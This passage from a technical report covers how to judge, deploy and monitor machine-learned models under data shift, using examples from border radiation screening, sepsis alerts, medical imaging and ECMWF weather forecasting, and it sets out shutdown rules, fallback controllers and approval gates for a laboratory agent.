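| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

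The 88% comes from the few cases where the weighted method gave a prediction. It withheld an average of 85% of predictions under the hard shifts, and 98% on the five data sets that required extrapolation. The predictions it gave were still unreliable on the concrete data, where it gave intervals for 3% of cases and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

There were too few relevant calibration cases, so better weights would not have solved the problem. Under most of the mild shifts, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio, and using it raised the share of withheld predictions from 26% to 28%. Like importance weighting in training, the method also can't correct a concept shift.

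The other methods failed for different reasons. Methods built on decision trees predict a constant beyond their training range. For buildings with 40% glazing, they repeated the heating load they had learned at 25%, and their intervals contained the true value in only 2–4% of cases. On data from a ship's engine, one Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of possible answers. The deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger. An agency could therefore use an ensemble to decide which cases to check first, even if it can't rely on the stated probabilities.

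A laboratory that can obtain labels from the new setting does better to recalibrate with them. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that the gains from recalibration under strong shifts levelled off after about 25 to 50 new atomic structures. Each structure supplies forces on many atoms, though, so 25 lorries would provide much less information.

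### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Another approach is to detect out-of-distribution cases directly and withhold the model's answer on all of them. Many detectors use the model's uncertainty or the distance between a case and the training data in the network's internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measures whether a case is out-of-distribution. The model is uncertain about a spectrum halfway between caesium and clay, but the training data may contain similar spectra. A network trained to separate known sources can also discard the features that would distinguish a new source, so the new source appears close to a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove these errors.

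Many classifiers convert a score s into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 8 gives 99.97%. If an unfamiliar input pushes the score far from the decision boundary, the classifier will be very confident even though no training case supports its answer. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, most networks trained on handwritten digits were highly confident about images that weren't digits.

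Predictions for unfamiliar cases aren't always wrong either, as the tests on left-out chemical elements showed. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that distance scores measure the shift rather than the error. When unfamiliar cases are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95% of them and 5% of the familiar ones would flag 95 unfamiliar vehicles and 4,995 familiar ones.

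### Livermore's attempts to predict failures

In *PAGER* (2023, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning), Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues at Livermore try to estimate the risk of error more directly by combining two scores for models that predict numbers. They train a network F on pairs, each containing a reference case r from the training data and the difference between r and the case of interest, x. The network learns to give the same prediction for x whichever reference it receives. To predict a new case, they average F(r, x − r) over several references and use the spread of those predictions as the uncertainty.

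The program then reverses the roles. It uses the new case as the reference and predicts training cases whose answers are known:

non-conformity = largest value over r of |y_r − F(x, r − x)|

where y_r is the known answer for r. A large error suggests that the new case doesn't fit the pattern the network has learned. PAGER sorts both scores into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and combines them:

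| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

To test PAGER, the researchers removed a middle range of answers from the training data and measured what percentage of the cases in the two safest categories had errors among the worst 20%. Random sorting would give about 20%. On data about how drugs bind to their targets, the figure was 9.3% for PAGER, compared with 16.5% and 29.2% for two other methods. Across the nine data sets in this test, the figure for PAGER's faster version was less than half that of the better alternative on four and slightly higher on one.

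In an experiment on estimating the rotation of photographs, combining the scores worked better than using either alone. Among the cases in the two safest categories, 13.5% had large errors when the researchers used only uncertainty, 13.2% when they used only non-conformity, and 10.4% when they used both. The faster version took 1.55 seconds for 1,000 simple test cases, so speed would not be an obstacle at the crossing.

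However, PAGER's categories are relative, so it always puts some cases in the safer ones, even if every prediction in the batch is terrible. Neither score uses the new case's true answer, so a concept shift would leave both unchanged.

PRoFILE, an earlier Livermore method, trains a second network alongside the main one to estimate its loss on each input. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, designed it to explain which features a prediction depends on, by hiding each feature and seeing how much the estimated loss changes. The second network reads the main network's internal features. In one version, training penalises it whenever it ranks a pair of cases in the wrong order. If case i has a larger true loss than case j, the penalty is

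max(0, estimated loss of j − estimated loss of i + margin)

The researchers trained both networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption. The estimated loss, averaged over 500 images, rose steadily with the severity of each corruption. A rise in this average could warn an operator that a whole batch has changed, but the result doesn't show how many individual errors the method would catch. Because the ranking version ignores the scale of the loss, its output can't be used directly to calculate costs.

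### How many answers to withhold

A risk–coverage curve shows what an agency gains by withholding more predictions. Coverage here means the share of cases the model answers, not the share of intervals that contain the truth. The testers rank cases by confidence, withhold everything below a threshold, and calculate

risk = errors among the answered cases / number of answered cases

They then repeat this for every threshold, which gives a curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* provides one point on such a curve. Without withholding, the model misclassified 34 of 1,000 images. The rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, which reduced the risk among the remaining predictions from 3.4% to 22/982, or 2.2%. This is an efficient use of 18 referrals, but the model still issued almost two-thirds of its errors.

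The curve treats all errors alike, so it can't choose the threshold for a border crossing. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is dangerous, and suppose a referral always gives the right answer at a cost of C_ref. The agency should refer the vehicle when the expected losses from clearing it, p × C_miss, and from opening it, (1 − p) × C_false, both exceed C_ref. This happens when

C_ref / C_miss < p < 1 − C_ref / C_false

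With the earlier losses of 10,000 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, and a loss of 2 for having an expert study the spectrum, this range runs from 0.0002 to 0.8. The agency clears vehicles below the range and opens those above it. A vehicle with a 0.005 probability of danger should go to the expert, even though its ordinary confidence score for being harmless would be 99.5%.

The upper limit depends heavily on how often the expert misses a source. If the expert misses 5% of sources, the expected loss from a referral becomes 2 + 500p, and the upper limit drops from 0.8 to about 0.016. Above that limit, inspectors should open the vehicle at once.

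Referrals also share the same experts, so if too many vehicles fall within the range, each one delays the others and the true cost of a referral rises. At a cost of 8, with a perfect expert, the range shrinks to between 0.0008 and 0.2. *AdaSwitch3D*, a system for outlining breast tumours in scans, sets its referral threshold to match a target workload rather than a target share of failures caught. This limits the workload, but after the data shift, the same workload may leave many more errors among the cases the system answers itself.

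### Which cases end up withheld

In medicine, predictions are often withheld in the cases where they are most needed. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* measured this for models that outline tumours in scans from outside their training data. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

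| Share of cases answered | Average Dice score | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.366 | 28.8% |
| 70% | 0.516 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.627 | 0% |

The confidence ranking was nearly as good as one made with knowledge of the true outlines. But when 70% of cases were answered, the 35 withheld cases had a median tumour volume of only 1.9 millilitres, and in 22 of them the model had found no tumour at all. Withholding these results is much safer than reporting that the liver is clear, but it also means the model helps least with small tumours, which radiologists are also most likely to overlook.

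*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similar problem with images of the digestive tract. When the model answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images among the cases it answered, and experts had to review the other 75% of cases.

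Withholding uncertain predictions can improve detection of the class that matters most. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, withholding the most uncertain 10% of cases raised accuracy on the remaining cases from 89.7% to 93.2% and reduced the share of cancers missed among them. The model still made some errors with high confidence.

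People may also respond badly to a missing answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from relying on wrong advice, but clinicians then left more of the conditions that needed treatment untreated. The experiment assumed a method that could identify the harmful predictions, which real methods do only imperfectly. At the crossing, an inspector might similarly take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the vehicle is safe. The agency should send test sources through the whole process and count how many the inspectors find when the model withholds its answer.

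## Putting the model into use: sign-off, fallback, monitoring and shutdown

After testing, the agency still has to decide what the model may do on its own and how anyone will notice if it stops working.

### From written conditions to limited authority

The agency first writes down the conditions in which it may rely on the model. For example, the earlier restriction to slow vehicles could become a maximum speed of 10 km/h, and "recently calibrated" could mean that the detector was calibrated within the past day. Staff or equipment must be able to check each condition before the model produces a result, so "normal traffic", which nobody can measure, would not qualify.

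The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live traffic but nobody at the crossing sees its outputs, and inspectors keep using their existing method. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends that hospitals consider such a trial whenever they use a model in a new setting. The trial can reveal faults that don't show up in stored data, such as readings that arrive too late to use. It can't show how inspectors will react to the alarms. The agency still has to stage test sources during the trial.

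Someone other than the developer should then decide whether the model is ready. The Sandia paper *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* proposes that an independent team check whether the model performs as well inside the full system as it did alone, using data from the place where it will run if possible. The sign-off should cover one version of the model with one alarm threshold, and the person who signs must be free to refuse.

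At first, the model should have authority only where its mistakes do little harm. At the crossing, it could stop vehicles that the existing method would clear, but not clear vehicles that the existing method would stop. A wrong output would then cause a needless inspection rather than a missed source. The agency could later let the model clear one well-tested type of cargo, such as tiles.

The agency should also set the shutdown rule before launch, since people find reasons to keep a system once they depend on it. The rule should specify the measurement that triggers a shutdown, the method that takes over, and a person on every shift who can shut the system down without calling a meeting.

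### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model added little to what doctors were already doing.

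Epic had reported much better results. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures was therefore also relying on that definition.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan turned off the sepsis alerts because nurses had said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift.

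*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%, so the remaining patients must also have been different. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

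A shutdown rule could have prompted a review sooner. The average share of patients with an alert stayed at 9–10% for the eight weeks before the first case, then reached 15% in the third week of the pandemic period. A rule requiring a review at 12% would have triggered one about a week before the share reached 21%. The 12% limit is easy to choose in hindsight, but a hospital could have based a similar limit on its normal variation.

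Michigan later resumed the alerts and, in late 2024, moved to a second version, which Epic had released in 2022. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions over 227,091 stays in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a silent trial of version 2 at nine hospitals before deciding whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also studied version 2 in silent mode, but without local retraining (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

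In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

| Study | Version | Ranking score | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
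| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 in all four health systems, but the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied another system's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there to 42%.

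In the silent trial, the model's ranking score depended on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. Under the definition used in training, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from doctors' suspicions.

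Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, but most studies count each hospital stay once. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted stays, but 24 when they counted individual predictions. This change in counting lowered the model's ranking score from 0.86 to 0.62. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation, an eight-hour mute reduced the score to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. Locally retrained versions did better on individual predictions, scoring 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' trial, though the two studies calculated their scores differently.

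### Handing control to a simpler system

A hospital can return to its doctors' judgement within hours, but a machine may need a replacement controller within seconds. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the system while a learned controller runs it. If the system nears a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a learned controller heats a chemical reactor that must stay below 200°C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 2°C per second. The monitor checks the temperature every second, the backup cooling takes up to five seconds to stop a rise, and the thermometer can read up to 3°C too low. The monitor must switch at

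limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + response time) − sensor error = 200 − 2 × (1 + 5) − 3 = 185°C

This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can leave its neural network unverified, but they have to verify the monitor, the switch and the cooling. Their assumption about the fastest temperature rise also has to be right, since a runaway reaction that heats the vessel by 5°C per second would break the guarantee. The monitor should return control to the learned controller only after the temperature has stayed well below 185°C for a while, or control could keep switching back and forth.

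The monitor needs its own thermometer. If it shares one with the learned controller and that thermometer sticks at 150°C, the controller keeps heating and the monitor detects no problem. A second neural network trained on the same data would also be a poor monitor because it could make the same errors as the first, as happened with the carbon models that agreed on wrong energies.

Runtime assurance is harder to apply at the border, because no instrument measures danger directly. The agency's fallback could be a simple rule that stops any vehicle whose total gamma count is well above background. It would stop many tile lorries and cause long queues, but inspectors could understand and test it. Like the model, the rule could miss sources behind thick shielding, so heavily shielded loads should go to an X-ray scanner.

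### Why ECMWF runs two forecasting systems

ECMWF (2025) put its learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025 beside IFS, its physics-based system. It reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures and about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF announced that it had added an ensemble of 51 learned forecasts, also run beside the physics-based system.

ECMWF can't simply switch off IFS, its older forecasting system, because the newer AIFS depends on it. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), learned models mostly rely on ERA5 and IFS analyses for training and forecasting. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes the same dependence in current operational systems generally.

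The physics-based forecasts also keep fine detail that learned models tend to blur. In *Hybrid forecasting*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues therefore steer the large-scale weather patterns in IFS towards those in AIFS, while IFS calculates the finer detail.

Parallel running also let ECMWF start using AIFS before it knew everything about the model. After the launch, ECMWF wrote in its newsletter that it could now begin to learn from forecasters how AIFS performed in individual weather events. ECMWF's user pages compare the two systems' scores and list known problems with each. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has adopted a similar policy. Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, quotes a spokesperson who said the agency's learned models supplement the physics-based ones and are not meant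 to replace them.

How much a second model adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size and correlation ρ, the error of their average is

error of one forecast × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate models reduces the error by only about 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by 19% if the correlation is 0.3. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were no more correlated with those of physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were with one another, and often less. In their simulation, adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the US National Hurricane Center's usual combination of models improved forecasts of storm position by an average of 28% and of wind strength by 6%. The centre's forecasters began using it in 2025 as one source among several.

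But a second model offers little protection against errors in the analysis from which both models start. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a learned system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. ECMWF is now bringing it into real-time use. The system could provide a more independent check, though a faulty satellite could still cause errors in its forecasts.

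### Monitoring when the truth comes late or never

Forecasters learn within days whether a storm arrived, but hospitals have more trouble checking their alerts, because an alert can affect the outcome used to judge it. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore help create the label that makes it look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but version 1 had already been issuing alerts.

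The quickest check is to compare the model's inputs and alarms with those from the silent trial. For example, a shift in the potassium peak would reveal gain drift. Some changes are easier to spot by asking staff. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, scanners, diagnosis codes and software updates among the events that hospitals should report to whoever oversees the model. Input statistics can miss a concept shift.

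The agency can also run its simple counting rule on every vehicle and record how often it disagrees with the model. If disagreement rises from 2% to 6%, something has changed, but the agency can't tell from the rate alone which method is wrong.

To find out, inspectors have to open some of the vehicles that the model cleared. Suppose it clears 100,000 in a week, 400 of them against the counting rule, and inspectors have time to open 400. They could open a random 200 of the disputed vehicles and a random 200 of the other 99,600. To estimate the total number of misses, the agency adds up

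1 / (chance that inspectors would have opened the vehicle)

for each source they find. A source in the disputed group counts as 2 and one in the other group as 498. If they find none in the larger group, the rule of three still allows for about 1,500 missed sources, so the agency should use the audit to find examples of errors and staged sources to measure the miss rate.

### False alerts from watching many variables

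Monitoring everything creates another problem. Suppose the agency tracks 50 statistics, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alert on any given day. If they vary independently, the chance of at least one false alert is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and the agency will get about 15 a month. Staff will soon stop investigating them. Lowering the chance for each statistic to 0.02% brings the daily total back to about 1%, but then a real change has to be larger before anyone notices it.

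With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. If lorries normally make up 20% of traffic, a month with 20.5% among 100,000 vehicles is about four standard errors from normal, yet the change probably has no effect on safety. An alert should therefore require a change that is likely to affect the expected loss enough to matter.

*The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) assumes that every model in use will eventually fail, and presents a method for finding the groups of cases where it has started to fail. As in conformal prediction, the method ranks each new error among errors from a period when the model worked. If most errors for refrigerated lorries rank near the top, the model has probably got worse on that group.

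To control false alerts across K groups, they use a version of a standard procedure. In its usual form, the program gives each group a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing had changed, and sorts the groups from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

k × α / [K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

and flags the first k groups. With 50 groups and α = 10%, a single flagged group needs a p-value below about 0.0004, but if five groups look bad together, the fifth needs only 0.0022. On average, at most 10% of the flagged groups will be false discoveries. The method needs some information about the right answers, though this can be incomplete. If an inspector can only narrow a source down to two isotopes, the program uses whichever one gives the model the smaller error.

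### Changing a model after approval

Monitoring will eventually suggest that the model needs retraining. For medical devices, FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how it will assess their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan. For example, FDA might authorise yearly retraining of a hospital model on new records, but not its use on children.

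Retraining changes the model's parameters, so earlier results no longer apply automatically. If the old and new models each miss 10 of 1,000 test sources, their scores are identical, but the new model could be missing ten sources that the old one caught. The agency should compare the two models case by case. It also has to rerun any mathematical proofs, recheck the calibration and choose the alarm threshold again.

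Repeated retraining gives bad models more chances to pass the test. A model that misses 1 in 1,000 sources has a 5% chance of passing the test of 3,000 staged trials described earlier. If the developer submits twelve such versions, each tested on new trials, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The agency should count the failed versions as well as the successful one, and keep the last approved version ready in case the new one performs badly.

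A model can also need new tests when nobody has changed it. In 2026, ECMWF upgraded AIFS and IFS together. Upgrading IFS alone would still have affected AIFS, because IFS supplies the analysis that AIFS starts from.

### When people trust the model, or never see its mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Finlayson and colleagues cite a computer aid for reading mammograms that made radiologists less likely to detect disease because they relied on it too much.

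At the crossing, suppose the model and an inspector each detect 90% of sources alone. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a vehicle, together they detect 99%. If the inspector waves through every vehicle the model clears, they detect at most the 90% that the model flags. Asking inspectors to record a judgement before they see the model's output would guard against this, though it takes time. Too many false alarms can cause the opposite problem, because people who answer 24 false alerts for each true one may start to ignore every alert.

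A language-model agent that runs laboratory equipment can read a result, choose the next experiment and send commands to the instruments before a scientist looks at anything, so there may be no one to catch an error. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step experiment will be free of errors only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Some errors may also damage later steps. An agent that misreads micromolar as millimolar could order a dose 1,000 times too large, then analyse the ruined sample as if it were valid.

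The same controls can work here if they operate outside the agent. A pump with a fixed maximum dose would block the thousandfold error whatever the agent wrote. The laboratory can let the agent repeat cheap measurements on its own but require a person's approval before it uses up a rare sample or heats anything flammable. The instruments should save their raw files where the agent can't change them, so that a scientist can check the agent's analysis independently. Asking a second language model to approve each command would protect less well, because both models might misread the same unit.

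### The cost of waiting

Every extra month of testing also delays the benefit if the new model is better than what people use now. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had version 1 of the sepsis model, although version 2 performed better at every site in the 2026 comparison. Hospitals that wait for perfect evidence on version 2 may be leaving patients with a worse alert. However, the comparison didn't measure deaths, so it can't show how many lives an earlier switch would save.

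Suppose the border agency expects a new model to reduce its losses by 9,000 units per 100,000 vehicles if it works as tested, but sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would add 100,000 units instead. The expected benefit of using it at once is

0.9 × 9,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = −1,900

so the agency should wait. But if monitoring would expose the flaw and stop the model after a quarter of that traffic, the possible loss falls to 25,000 and the expected benefit becomes +5,600. A reliable shutdown can therefore justify earlier use. The calculation helps less with a flaw that makes the model miss sources, because the agency might not discover it in time.

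Limiting the model's authority avoids part of this dilemma. If the model can only add alarms, it starts catching extra sources straight away, and the agency can keep testing whether to let it clear vehicles. This works as long as inspectors can handle the extra alarms and don't relax their own checks.

The agency should also avoid becoming so dependent on a model that it can no longer test a replacement safely. In the 2026 sepsis comparison, the ideal was to test both versions together silently, but the hospitals couldn't do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care. Regular practice days on the fallback method would keep inspectors able to work without the model and show how long the queues become.
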